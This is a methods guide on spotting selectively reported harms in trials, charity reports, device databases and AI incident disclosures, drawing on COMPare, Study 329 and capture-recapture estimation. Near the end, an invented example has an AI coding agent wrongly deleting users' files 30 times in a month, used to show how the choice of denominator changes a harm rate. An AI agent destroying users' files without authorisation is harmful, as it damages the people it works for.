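Anxiety gets the code R1 because, according to the grant application, a single questionnaire would measure both confidence and anxiety. The charity reported confidence, so it must have the answers on anxiety. Coding attendance and marks requires more judgement. Schools record both for every pupil, so the charity could easily have obtained them, and the dozen "issues" may include pupils who fell behind in other subjects. The 94% figure was not in the plan, and it has no code because ORBIT does not cover added outcomes. *Assessment of outcome reporting bias in studies included in Campbell systematic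 reviews* (Littell, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) notes this limitation.

Tutored pupils were better at maths at the end of the year, but the report is no evidence that the tutoring was harmless. The charity fully reported one of its eight outcomes, and the results may have influenced five of the gaps in its reporting, including those for both harms. These gaps do not show that anxiety rose or marks fell, since the charity may have run out of time to analyse the data. A funder should ask for the average anxiety score and the average mark in the missed subjects, with the number of pupils in each group, which the charity could provide in an afternoon if it has the data.

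### The COMPare project

In 2015, researchers at the University of Oxford began checking trials as journals published them and asking the journals to correct any misreporting. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) gives the results for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. For each trial, one researcher compared the article with the plan, a second checked the work, and a senior academic repeated it, which took one to seven hours in total. The team judged the articles against CONSORT, the main guideline on reporting randomised trials. CONSORT allows investigators to change their outcomes if they declare and explain the change, so the team counted any declared change as correct reporting.

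The investigators had correctly reported 76% of their 97 planned primary outcomes and 55% of their 818 planned secondary outcomes. They had also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, more than five per trial on average. The team found discrepancies in 58 trials (87%) and sent a letter about each. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none, and *The Lancet* published 16 of 20 after an average delay of 150 days. Only one trial received a formal correction to its outcomes.

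Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that planned outcomes can prove to be poor, and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". They also called registry entries outdated and vague, and accused the team of checking only for identical wording. The *New England Journal* argued that it had no space for every outcome and that interested readers could compare planned and reported outcomes themselves.

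Some of these objections are weak. COMPare did not require identical wording and accepted declared changes. It used registry entries only where it could not find a protocol from before the trial, and none of the five *Annals* trials had a public one. Lack of space is also a poor excuse for dropping planned outcomes from articles that include several unplanned ones.

In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues analysed replies from 20 teams of trial investigators, some of whom made better points. One team objected that COMPare counted each time point as a separate outcome, which had produced 21 unplanned outcomes for that team's trial. This practice inflates the totals, but investigators who measure something seven times can choose the most flattering result, and changes of timing are common. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a check of 285 trials in gastroenterology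 and hepatology journals, found that 76 had a major discrepancy in a primary outcome, most often in the timing of measurement.

Another team replied that they had fixed their outcomes before anyone knew which patients had received which treatment. If so, the results could not have influenced the choice of outcomes, which is a good defence against a charge of selective reporting. The team should still have declared the change, and COMPare found that they had published several conflicting lists of outcomes.

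A discrepancy can also be real without hiding anything. The investigators in a hepatitis C trial registered the number of patients who stopped treatment because of adverse events as a primary outcome but reported it as a secondary one. COMPare recorded this as an error, although the article reported that one of the 624 patients had stopped. The 87% is therefore the share of trials that broke a reporting rule. Probably a good deal fewer misled readers about benefits or harms, but the COMPare team did not try to estimate how many.

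Most public information about these exchanges comes from the COMPare team, which was a party to the dispute. But the team published its coding for every trial, and the investigators and editors had good reason to look for mistakes. The team acknowledged two errors among 756 discrepancies. Both errors involved outcomes that the investigators had reported in different words.

Language models could save some of the labour. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, gave small open models 2,496 pairs of planned and reported outcomes and asked whether each pair matched. A majority vote of three models was right for 90% of the pairs, but answering "no" every time would have been right for 79%, because most pairs did not match. About a quarter of the matches the models declared were wrong, and these errors matter most here, because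 a false match conceals a missing outcome. One model whose mistakes were examined sometimes failed to recognise medical abbreviations or accepted a partial report as a complete one. Current frontier models would probably do much better, but a person should still check every match that involves a harm.

### Where the comparison fails

Often there is no plan to compare with. Only 29 of the 67 trials in COMPare had a public protocol from before the trial, and these were trials in leading journals. When the team asked for the protocol of one *Annals* trial, which the article described as available on request, the drug company replied that it was confidential. The position is worse outside drug research. Littell and colleagues cite a study of 112 psychotherapy trials, in which the investigators had registered 67 trials at all and only 27 in advance. (A later section covers what can replace a protocol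 for AI models.)

Investigators who register a trial late can write a plan that matches their results. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect* examined 559 published trials and found that investigators had registered 92 (16.5%) only after completing them. Another 74 registry entries had no clear primary outcome, so almost any result would have fitted them. Readers can check for late registration by comparing the date of the plan with the date the first participant joined.

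A plan that names no harms is a more serious problem for this check, because a report that omits harms will match it. The reader then has to ask what a competent study of this kind would have reported, which works only for well-known harms. Under Cochrane's 2011 criteria, which *Rethinking the assessment of risk of bias due to selective reporting* reproduces, a study is at high risk of bias if it lacks a key outcome that such a study would be expected to report, whether or not the investigators planned it.

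Finally, investigators sometimes have good reasons to change their outcomes. A test may prove unreliable, or a school may refuse to share its records. The COMPare team added two outcomes at the end of its study, and declared them. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies* put the share of studies with a changed primary outcome at 29% to 37%, and the share with a changed secondary outcome at 50% to 75%. But most of the articles it covered did not record whether the investigators had disclosed the changes, so nobody knows how many were concealed.

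### How consistently specialists apply it

The Campbell Collaboration publishes systematic reviews of social programmes, including many in education and crime prevention, and requires its reviewers to assess the risk of bias in each study. In 2023 Littell and colleagues published a plan to examine how Campbell reviews from 2020 to 2022 assessed outcome reporting bias, including whether the reviewers consulted protocols and gave reasons for their ratings. One prominent Campbell review had given them reason for concern. Its reviewers rated most studies as low risk without explaining why, and when others applied the review's stated criteria to 41 of the studies, they reached the same rating in only 7% of cases.

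Selective reporting is also hard to judge. Littell and colleagues cite scores for agreement between raters of 0.13 for Cochrane's original tool for assessing bias and 0.30 for its replacement, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. They found no scores for ORBIT.

Reviewers also depart from their own plans. *Outcome reporting bias in Cochrane systematic reviews* (2020) compared 350 Cochrane reviews with their protocols and found that 150 had changed their outcomes. In 35 of these, the reviewers made the changes when they already knew the trial results, which put the reviews at high risk of bias.

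One reader's rating of a gap is therefore weak evidence by itself. Kirkham and colleagues recommend that at least two people classify each gap independently and then discuss their differences. They also suggest recording the reason for each rating and quoting the relevant words from the report, so that anyone who disagrees can see where their reading differs.

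## Looking for harms in records the author did not write

A report can match its plan and still omit harms, because the plan named none or because nobody outside the organisation has seen the plan. The reader then needs a second record of the same events, preferably one that the report's authors did not control, such as a school's attendance register, or did not expect outsiders to read, such as a drug company's internal file on a trial.

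### Matching events one by one

Comparing totals is quick but unreliable. If a charity's report describes ten incidents and the local schools' logs also describe ten, they may be the same ten incidents or 20 different ones. To find out, the reader has to match individual incidents across the two records.

The reader first limits the comparison to events, dates and sites that both records could have covered. The reader then lists every event found in either record, with its date, place and original description. Names are rarely necessary, because the date and place usually identify an event.

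An event that seems to appear only in the outside record may have an innocent explanation, such as the report defining incidents more narrowly or including the event under another name. If no such explanation fits, the reader should ask the authors why they left it out. The reader should also compare descriptions of events that appear in both records, because they may differ. In the invented mentoring programme, the charity might mention a pupil who "took a break from the programme", while the school's log shows that she stopped coming to school in the week her mentor quit.

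### Which records to look for

The table ranks common sources by how well they can show how many harms occurred, and in which group.

| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forms on individual participants | Each recorded event, in the words of the person who saw it | Organisations seldom release them, and they take a long time to read |
| Full clinical study reports | Most recorded events, with the size of each group | The company has already sorted and labelled the events |
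| Regulators' reviews | An outside expert's reading of the company's data, sometimes including unpublished trials | They depend on what the company submitted |
| Court documents | Unpublished studies, and what staff knew about them | Lawyers choose the extracts, and much stays sealed |
| Complaint files | Harms that nobody planned to measure | Most people who are harmed do not complain |
| Accounts by staff and participants | How a harm came about | They cannot give a rate, and memories and motives vary |
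| Public incident databases | That a particular event happened | They lack a denominator and depend on publicity |

Someone who wants to know whether an organisation shelved a study should instead start with court documents, if there are any.

Clinical study reports rank high because they have no word limit and follow a set structure. Hodkinson's *Assessments of harms using unpublished clinical study reports* describes a comparison of these reports with journal articles for trials of the drug orlistat. Data missing from the articles produced five statistically significant results, three for adverse events and two for serious adverse events. The paper also describes a Cochrane review of the flu drug oseltamivir. Sparse published data had hampered the reviewers in 2009, so they based a later version entirely on clinical study reports and regulators' comments, and found a small benefit and a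 higher risk of harm.

Complaints, personal accounts and incident databases, the last three rows of the table, are nearly always what Junqueira and colleagues call non-systematic assessment, which relies on people to volunteer what happened. In systematic assessment, investigators put the same test or questions to every participant. Non-systematic sources are good for finding harms that nobody expected, but the absence of reports is weak evidence that no harm occurred.

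### Study 329

Researchers have been able to compare the journal article on Study 329, a drug trial, with the drug company's study report and some of the original forms. Between 1994 and 1997, the company, SmithKline Beecham (now part of GSK), enrolled 275 adolescents with major depression. For eight weeks they took the antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil or Seroxat), the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. The journal article, Keller (2001), concluded that the results were evidence that paroxetine was effective and safe in adolescents.

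In 2013, an initiative to correct misreported trials asked GSK whether it would publish a new account of the study. GSK did not offer to, and maintained that the article was not false or misleading. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, therefore reanalysed the trial from the company's documents. They found that neither drug was better than placebo on any outcome in the protocol, and that both did more harm. The three accounts give different numbers of patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour:

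| Account | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95 patients) | Placebo (87 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The reanalysis includes one merely possible case in each of the imipramine and placebo groups. It also covers the period in which patients gradually came off the drugs, which accounts for some of the difference. But the company's report already listed two more paroxetine patients than the article did.

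The rate on paroxetine is about five times the rate on placebo in both the article and the reanalysis, but the gap between the groups grows from about four patients in every 100 to nearly ten.

#### How the labels hid the events

The investigators wrote down each event in their own words. Company staff then replaced those words with standard terms from a coding dictionary so they could count similar events together. SmithKline Beecham used its own dictionary, in which the term for suicidal thoughts and acts was "emotional lability", which most readers would take to mean mood swings. GSK's *Appendix VII*, a set of case narratives, includes an example from a different paroxetine trial, where the investigator wrote "suicidal gesture" and the company coded it as "emotional lability".

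Keller's table of common adverse effects lists six paroxetine patients with "emotional lability" and does not use the word "suicidal". The text explains in brackets that the five serious cases involved suicidal ideation or gestures, but someone who relied on the table or the conclusion would have missed this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noticed the term "emotional lability" in 2003, when it reviewed data on paroxetine in children. An analysis of the case descriptions then suggested that the drug increased the risk of suicidal behaviour.

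Le Noury and colleagues recoded the investigators' original descriptions using MedDRA, the dictionary that the FDA and GSK now use. MedDRA's terms, such as "suicidal ideation" and "self harm/attempted suicide", stay closer to those descriptions.

The article also grouped psychiatric events with headaches and dizziness under "nervous system", a category with 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo. Headaches and dizziness made up 54 of the paroxetine events and 50 of the placebo events. Without them, there were 61 events on paroxetine and 15 on placebo. Including these common, mostly harmless symptoms made the groups look much more alike than they were.

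Another rule limited the article's table to effects that occurred in at least 5% of patients in a group. Le Noury and colleagues give the example of agitation, which a coder might enter as agitation, anxiety, nervousness, hyperkinesis or emotional lability. A problem split this way could affect more than 10% of patients and still be left out of the table, because no single term reaches 5%.

The reported reasons for stopping treatment were just as uninformative. The company's report attributed none of the paroxetine patients' withdrawals during the eight weeks to suicidality, but six to an "intercurrent illness". The reanalysis, which also included the period when patients were coming off the drug, attributed five withdrawals to suicidality.

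Finally, the article played down serious events by relying on the investigators' opinions about what caused them. Eleven patients on paroxetine and two on placebo had a serious adverse event, but the investigators attributed only one of the 11, a headache, to paroxetine. A doctor can rarely tell whether a drug made a particular depressed teenager suicidal, which is why trials compare groups. Some judgements were also odd. One investigator, who knew that a patient was on placebo, called the patient's suicidal event "definitely related" to treatment because the placebo had not worked.

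#### What the original forms added

Even the company's study report was incomplete. GSK gave the reanalysis team access to the forms for all 275 patients, about 77,000 pages, but only through a remote screen that displayed one page at a time. The team spent about a thousand hours on the forms of 93 patients, chosen mainly because they had dropped out or become suicidal. The forms of the 31 who took paroxetine contained 159 adverse events, but the study report's listings contained 136. Twelve of the 23 missing events were psychiatric. The listings also lacked 17 events for patients on imipramine and ten for patients on placebo.

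These patients were not a random sample, so the shortfall may differ for the rest. Le Noury and colleagues concluded that the study report was enough to check whether the drugs worked, but that checking harms requires the forms.

#### The original authors' reply

The original investigators first responded in a letter quoted by Psych News Alert (2015). They wrote that it was unsurprising that methods developed in the 15 years since could improve the analysis of adverse events. In their full response in January 2016, *Response from the authors of the original Study 329*, Keller, Birmaher and colleagues (2016) called the reanalysis biased and defended their conclusions as justified by what researchers knew at the time.

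Keller and colleagues are right that MedDRA was not available to them, but this matters more to whether they acted in good faith than to whether readers got an accurate account, because the investigators' own descriptions were in the files from the beginning. Keller and colleagues also complained that the reanalysis had arbitrarily relabelled emotional lability as suicidality, but this objection is weak because their own article had explained the term in much the same way.

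They had a better point about timing. The original article covered only the eight weeks of treatment, so its five cases cannot be compared directly with the reanalysis's 11. Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge that the figures would change if the later period were handled differently or if three particular cases were coded differently.

Keller and colleagues wrote that the people who recoded the events knew which drug each patient had taken, but Le Noury and colleagues reported that they did all the coding blind. The reanalysis team posted its worksheets online, so anyone who doubts the coding can redo it.

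Keller and colleagues also argued that the rise in suicidality was not statistically significant. They cited an FDA analysis in which the confidence interval for Study 329 ran from 0.42 to 33.21 times the risk on placebo. That range includes both a lower risk and a very large increase, so the result does not show that the drug was safe. When the same analysis combined trials of paroxetine and similar antidepressants in young people, the risk on the drugs was 1.96 times the risk on placebo (confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98).

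Two members of the reanalysis team were not disinterested either. They disclosed that they had done paid or expert work for people suing drug companies. The team's numbers deserve more trust than the article's mainly because other people can check them.

The journal put no notice on the 2001 article until September 2025, when it added an expression of concern. According to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025), GSK had agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawful promotion of the drug for adolescents and allegations about its role in the article. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge dismissed a suit seeking retraction because the plaintiff lacked standing, without ruling on the merits. Demasi's *Elsevier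 sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329* describes a later suit by the same lawyer, this time seeking a corrective notice.

### What court documents can add

Litigation also produced evidence about who wrote the article. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, citing company documents released in a lawsuit, reports that a writer at a medical communications firm produced every draft, with limited input from the named authors. The article thanked her for "editorial assistance". The named authors have denied that it was ghostwritten.

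Sometimes a study becomes known only through court documents. Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (November 2025) reported on a filing by lawyers for US school districts suing Meta and other social media companies. The filing describes a 2020 project, code-named Mercury, in which Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen to test what happened when people stopped using Facebook and Instagram. According to the internal documents it cites, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others. Meta did not publish the findings and called off further work.

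The filing alleges that Meta said internally that negative media coverage of the company had tainted the results. It also alleges that staff privately told Nick Clegg, then head of global public policy, that the conclusions were valid. One employee reportedly compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes.

Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm*, a Meta spokesman said that the work was only a pilot, and that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it.

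This is a reasonable scientific objection. People know whether they have given up Facebook, so their expectations can influence how they say they feel, and a week is a short time. But a company that thinks a pilot is flawed can publish it with a warning or run a better study. Under the definition of selective reporting used here, the test is whether Meta would have stopped the research if the same method had produced a flattering result. We cannot tell from the public extracts, because the plaintiffs' lawyers selected them and most of the underlying documents remain sealed.

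Meta also has a general argument for keeping such research private. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior analyst at the company told a Tennessee jury that outsiders would misinterpret it, as he believed they had after an earlier leak. That may well happen, but the same argument would justify withholding any unwelcome result. A related case by several US states went to trial in August 2026, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?*

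Readers could not have discovered the Mercury project by comparing a plan with a report, because Meta published neither.

### When the maker files the reports

The closest medical parallel to AI incident reporting is the US system for reporting problems with medical devices. Manufacturers have to tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days of learning of them. The FDA publishes the reports in a searchable database called MAUDE, but the manufacturer usually decides how to describe and categorise each event.

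Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, checked whether manufacturers filed these reports on time. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*, they examined more than 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. These included 13,587 reports of deaths, 1.55 million of injuries and 2.87 million of malfunctions. Manufacturers filed about 600,000 of the reports (13.6%) late, and about two thirds of the late reports came more than six months after the manufacturer had learned of the event.

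Many other reports had missing or invalid dates, so nobody can tell whether they were late. These and the late reports made up nearly 30% of the total (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). Three manufacturers filed about half of the late reports (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2025, *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events*). This may partly reflect how many devices they sell, but it means the average is a poor guide to any one company.

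An early search will miss reports that reach the database late, so it is worth repeating the search after six months or a year and comparing the date of each event with the date the FDA received the report.

A report can also be filed on time but under the wrong category. Lalani and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, searched the written descriptions in MAUDE for phrases that indicate a death. Some of the reports filed under other categories, such as injury or malfunction, described patients who had died. As with "emotional lability", the event was described accurately but mislabelled. Anyone using an incident database should search the descriptions as well as the categories.

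A database contains only the events that somebody reported, even if every report is filed perfectly. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) quotes an editorial on the study that calls for active surveillance, in which researchers look for harms in routine health records instead of waiting for manufacturers to report them.

### Estimating how many events are on no list

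Researchers can sometimes use two incomplete lists of events to estimate how many events are missing from both. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If 20% of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about 20% of the fish in the lake.

The same reasoning works for incidents. In an invented example, an AI developer lists 60 incidents, an outside database lists 40 from the same period, and 12 appear on both lists. The database therefore contains 12 of the developer's 60 incidents, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all the incidents that occurred, its 40 incidents imply a total of 200. In general,

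estimated total = (events on list A × events on list B) ÷ events on both lists

which here is 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200. The two lists contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents, so the estimate implies that another 112 are on neither list.

The estimate of 200 is imprecise because it depends on an overlap of only 12. A common correction for small samples lowers it to 191, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 118 to 265. If the analyst missed four of the 12 matches because the lists described the incidents differently, the overlap would be eight and the estimate would rise to 300.

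The calculation also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. Developers' disclosures will often break this assumption. A developer risks much less by acknowledging an incident that journalists have already covered than by revealing one that nobody outside knows about. The database may also have copied incidents from the developer's announcements. Either practice increases the overlap between the lists, which lowers the estimate.

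The error can be large. If 300 incidents occurred, and the developer's list of 60 includes 30 of the 40 in the database because those were already public, the formula gives 60 × 40 ÷ 30 = 80. The two lists contain 70 different incidents between them, so only about ten would seem to be missing from both, when in fact 230 are. A large overlap can therefore mean that the developer has disclosed nearly everything, or little beyond what was already public.

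Differences in severity also lower the estimate, because serious incidents are more likely than minor ones to reach both lists, which increases the overlap. Estimating serious and minor incidents separately reduces this problem if there are enough of each.

Dependence between the lists can also make the estimate too high. If the developer mostly lists problems from its internal tests and the database mostly lists complaints from users, few incidents will appear on both lists. The method makes sense only if the lists cover the same kinds of event.

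A third list can help detect dependence between the first two. For instance, an analyst could take the incidents in a regulator's files and check whether those on the developer's list are more likely than the others to be in the database. If they are, the simple estimate is probably too low. An auditor with access to the developer's internal log could use it instead of the published list, since staff may record an incident before they know whether it will become public. Someone with only the two public lists should usually treat the estimate as a rough minimum, provided that the lists cover the same kinds of incident and the incidents are matched reliably.

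## Checking whether the numbers are plausible

Readers often have only the report itself, with no plan or second record to check it against. Some simple calculations can still show how much weight a claim of "no harms" deserves, whether a count is implausibly low, and how much missing figures could change the result.

### What a count of zero means

If a harm affects a proportion p of participants, the chance that none of n participants suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still give a clean record 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound on the harm's true rate. It is approximately

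upper bound = 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. "No harms in 100 participants" is therefore compatible with a harm that affects nearly 3% of people. The approximation works well for more than about 30 participants, and anyone who wants 99% confidence can replace the 3 with 4.6.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their keyhole operations. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that had too few beds with heart monitors and put low-risk patients with a suspected heart attack in ordinary beds. After six months and 100 patients, nothing had gone wrong. But even if one such patient in 200 has a cardiac arrest, there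 is about a 60% chance that none of 100 patients will have one.

The rule assumes that staff would have recorded the harm if it had occurred. If they notice only a fraction d of cases, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (n × d). With 100 participants and staff who notice half the cases, it is 6%. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, advise reviewers who see a zero to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A report that doesn't mention a harm should not count as a zero. Loke and colleagues say it is usually safest to assume that nobody looked for the harm or recorded it.

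The upper bound is also a poor estimate of the rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug companies, following regulators' guidance, use the rule to assign a frequency to adverse effects discovered only after a drug went on sale. If the trials had 300 participants, the rule gives a frequency of up to one in 100, even for a reaction that affects one patient in 100,000.

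*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for combining a count of zero with what is already known, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". For example, if earlier evaluations of similar programmes found five harms among 1,000 participants, and a new one finds none among 100, the best estimate falls only from 0.5% to about 0.45% (5 in 1,100), provided the earlier participants are a fair guide to the new ones. But someone has to decide which earlier programmes are similar enough, and a programme's developer has an incentive to choose the safe ones.

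### Fewer events than there should be

Some adverse events happen whether or not a programme causes them. Suppose that 2% of teenagers in an area have an emergency hospital admission each year, and a charity that worked with 300 of them for a year reports none. The expected number is 300 × 0.02 = 6. If events occur independently of one another, then

chance of no events = e^(−expected number)

which here is e^(−6), or about 0.25%. The chance of one event or none is 1.7%, and the chance of two or fewer is 6%, so a report of two admissions would not be remarkable.

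The programme's safety cannot explain the zero, because even a harmless programme should have had about six admissions. Most likely, nobody asked about hospital visits. The participants may also have been unusually healthy, for example because the charity accepted only teenagers who could commit to weekly sessions. The charity may have concealed admissions, but the calculation doesn't favour that explanation over the others. The 0.25% is the chance of recording no admissions if the charity counted them properly and its participants were typical, not the chance that the charity is honest.

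The result also depends on the background rate, which has to cover the same kind of people over the same length of time. If the charity followed its teenagers for only six months, the expected number of admissions falls to three and the chance of seeing none rises to 5%. Clustering also raises that chance. If the six expected admissions came in groups of three, for example because of car accidents, the charity should expect two groups, and the chance of seeing none is 14%.

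ZAZIC, a consortium that performed 205,847 circumcisions for HIV prevention in Zimbabwe between 2014 and 2017, ran this kind of check on itself. It had recorded moderate or severe adverse events in 0.3% of the circumcisions, which Marongwe, Gonouya and colleagues (2019), in *Trust but verify*, thought was too low. They note that the country as a whole had recorded about 2,825 adverse events from 807,060 circumcisions, when the usual benchmark of 2% would give about 16,141. That comparison is weak grounds for suspicion, because the benchmark is a standard for acceptable safety and a good programme might beat it. But ZAZIC then sent expert clinicians to six busy sites to examine patients alongside the local staff. They found adverse events in 27 of 585 patients (4.6%), while the same sites had reported a rate of 0.2% over three years. If the higher rate had applied throughout those years, the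 sites would have missed about 3,000 events.

The cause seems to have been poor record-keeping. Local clinicians recognised and treated the problems correctly, but some gave antibiotics for an infection without recording it, and rural clinics lacked the forms. For one three-month period at one site, the register listed five adverse events, the official forms listed two, and the national database listed none. The figure of 3,000 may be too high, because men who heal well often skip their check-ups, so problems are more common among the men clinicians see. Marongwe and colleagues found no sign that the programme had missed any event that left permanent damage.

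If a report gives figures for each site, readers can estimate the background rate for one site from the others. *An Open-Source R Package for Detection of Adverse Events Under-Reporting* (Koneswarakantha, Adyanthaya and colleagues, 2024) describes software that repeatedly shuffles a trial's patients among its sites and counts how often chance alone gives a site as few events as it reported. Three drug companies tested it. In one company's simulation of a trial with many events, the software flagged 98% of sites that had left out half their events, but only 27% of sites that had left out a quarter. In a simulation based on the company's real trials, which had fewer events, the figures were 49% and 21%.

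The method assumes that every site has similar patients, which is often untrue. In another company's more varied simulation, it flagged 15% of the sites that had reported properly. It also cannot detect a site that leaves a few serious events out of a long list, or undercounting that is equal across all sites. The third company looked at real sites with known reporting failures and found that 30% of them had reported more events than average.

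### When some sites report nothing

Suppose a programme runs at ten sites, each with 100 participants and 100 controls, and only four sites report a particular harm. Those four report 12 cases among 400 participants and 10 among 400 controls, a ratio of 1.2. A reader might conclude that the programme makes little difference to that harm.

Suppose that the six sites that supplied no figures had 30 cases among 600 participants and 15 among 600 controls. Across all sites, there would then be 42 cases among 1,000 participants and 25 among 1,000 controls. The true ratio would be 1.68, and the extra harm would be 17 cases per 1,000 participants instead of five. The report's figures would be correct but drawn from sites that were not typical.

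A reader who doesn't know the missing figures can do a sensitivity analysis, which means trying several possibilities to see which would change the conclusion. The ratio stays at 1.2 if the sites with missing figures resembled the others, but is close to 1.7 if they had twice as many cases among participants as among controls. The reader then has to judge which is more plausible, and that depends heavily on why the figures are missing. A site that lost its records in a flood is probably typical, but one that collected the data and declined to share them may not be.

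This happens in medical research too. A conference presentation, *The impact of outcome reporting bias on systematic reviews*, describes a review of aspirin in which only 14 of 22 studies contributed data on bleeding in the stomach or gut. The investigators in the other eight had clearly measured bleeding but gave no figures for it. The presenters applied a method from *Application and investigation of a bound for outcome reporting bias* (Williamson and Gamble, 2007), which calculates the largest bias the missing results could plausibly have caused. With this adjustment, the risk of bleeding was 2.55 times as high on aspirin as on placebo.

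### The Copas method

Copas, Marson and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based sensitivity analysis for outcome reporting bias in the meta analysis*, offer a way to estimate the effect of missing results instead of only its limit. It uses the ORBIT classification of gaps as high or low risk, and treats benefits and harms differently:

- If a benefit is missing and the risk is high, the method assumes that the result was not statistically significant.
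- If a harm is missing and the risk is high, it assumes that the result pointed towards more harm in the treated group, whether or not it was significant.
- If the risk is low, it assumes that the gap had nothing to do with the result, and ignores the study.

Let θ be the logarithm of the true relative risk, so that θ = 0 means no effect and a positive θ means that the treatment does harm. The studies that reported the harm give an ordinary pooled estimate, θ̂, with standard error s. A silent study with standard error σ would have pointed towards harm with probability Φ(θ ÷ σ), where Φ(x) is the chance that a value from a standard normal distribution is below x. The adjusted estimate is the value of θ that maximises

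−(θ − θ̂)² ÷ 2s² + the sum of log Φ(θ ÷ σ) over the high-risk silent studies

The first term keeps the answer close to the reported data, and the second pulls it upwards, more strongly when more studies are silent. Silent studies have no published standard error, so Copas and colleagues estimate σ from the number of participants, assuming that σ² is inversely proportional to that number.

Assuming that all six silent sites had results pointing towards harm raises the ratio for the ten sites from 1.2 to about 1.9, if each site is treated as a small trial and the events are spread evenly. The 95% confidence interval moves from 0.5–2.7 to 1.04–3.8, so a result that was compatible with no harm becomes statistically significant. The whole change comes from that assumption, because the silent sites supplied no data.

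Copas and colleagues applied the method to the 12 trials of the epilepsy drug topiramate for which an earlier section described the outcome matrix. These are four of the 14 outcomes:

| Outcome | Trials reporting it | High-risk gaps | Relative risk before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from seizures (benefit) | 6 | 5 | 3.41 | 2.66 |
| Fatigue (harm) | 9 | 2 | 2.19 | 2.22 |
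| Nausea and vomiting (harm) | 4 | 7 | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| Speech difficulty (harm) | 3 | 8 | 3.37 | 4.48 |

The estimate for fatigue barely changed because most trials had reported it. The results for nausea and speech difficulty both became statistically significant, but they depend most on the assumptions because most trials gave no usable figures for either.

The main assumption is that the people who classified the gaps made no mistakes. If even one gap classified as high-risk concealed a reassuring result, the adjustment would be too large. The basic version also assumes that the treatment has the same relative effect in every study, though Copas and colleagues also give a version that lets the effect vary. The formula for σ matters less, since doubling or halving the estimated variances did not change which topiramate results were significant.

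In simulations, the adjusted estimates were more accurate overall than the unadjusted ones for all 14 outcomes. The simulations removed results by the same rule that the method assumes, which weakens this evidence for the method. Even with that advantage, the method overcorrected when most trials did not report the outcome. For nausea, the relative risk was typically about 12% too low before adjustment and 12% too high after it.

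Copas and colleagues recommend publishing the adjusted and unadjusted figures side by side, so that readers can see how much depends on the missing results. Kirkham and colleagues describe a web tool that does the calculation. Copas and colleagues limit the method to randomised trials, so for a charity's sites or an AI developer's tests it can at most be used to explore hypothetical scenarios.

### Choosing what to divide by

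A count of harms means little without a denominator, and authors can usually choose from several. Suppose an AI coding agent wrongly deletes files 30 times in a month, each time for a different user.

| Unit | Number in the month | Rate of wrongful deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 2,000 | 1 in 67 |
| Sessions | 60,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Commands run | 3,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

All three rates are correct. Someone deciding whether to use the agent needs the rate per user, while an engineer comparing two versions may prefer the rate per command. A reader can convert between them if the report gives the amount of use:

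risk per user ≈ rate per command × commands per user

If harm occurs in 1 in 100,000 commands, a user who runs 1,500 commands has about a 1.5% chance of being harmed, or 1 in 67. If a report gives the rate per command but not how many commands a typical user runs, the reader cannot work out the risk to a user.

The denominator should also include only occasions on which the harm could have happened. If the agent had permission to delete files in only 6,000 of the 60,000 sessions, the relevant rate is 1 in 200 sessions. Crash rates per mile have the same problem. If a self-driving car service has nine crashes in a million miles of city driving and one in four million miles on motorways, its overall rate is two per million miles, but a passenger in the city faces a rate of nine. The company could lower the overall rate further by driving more on motorways.

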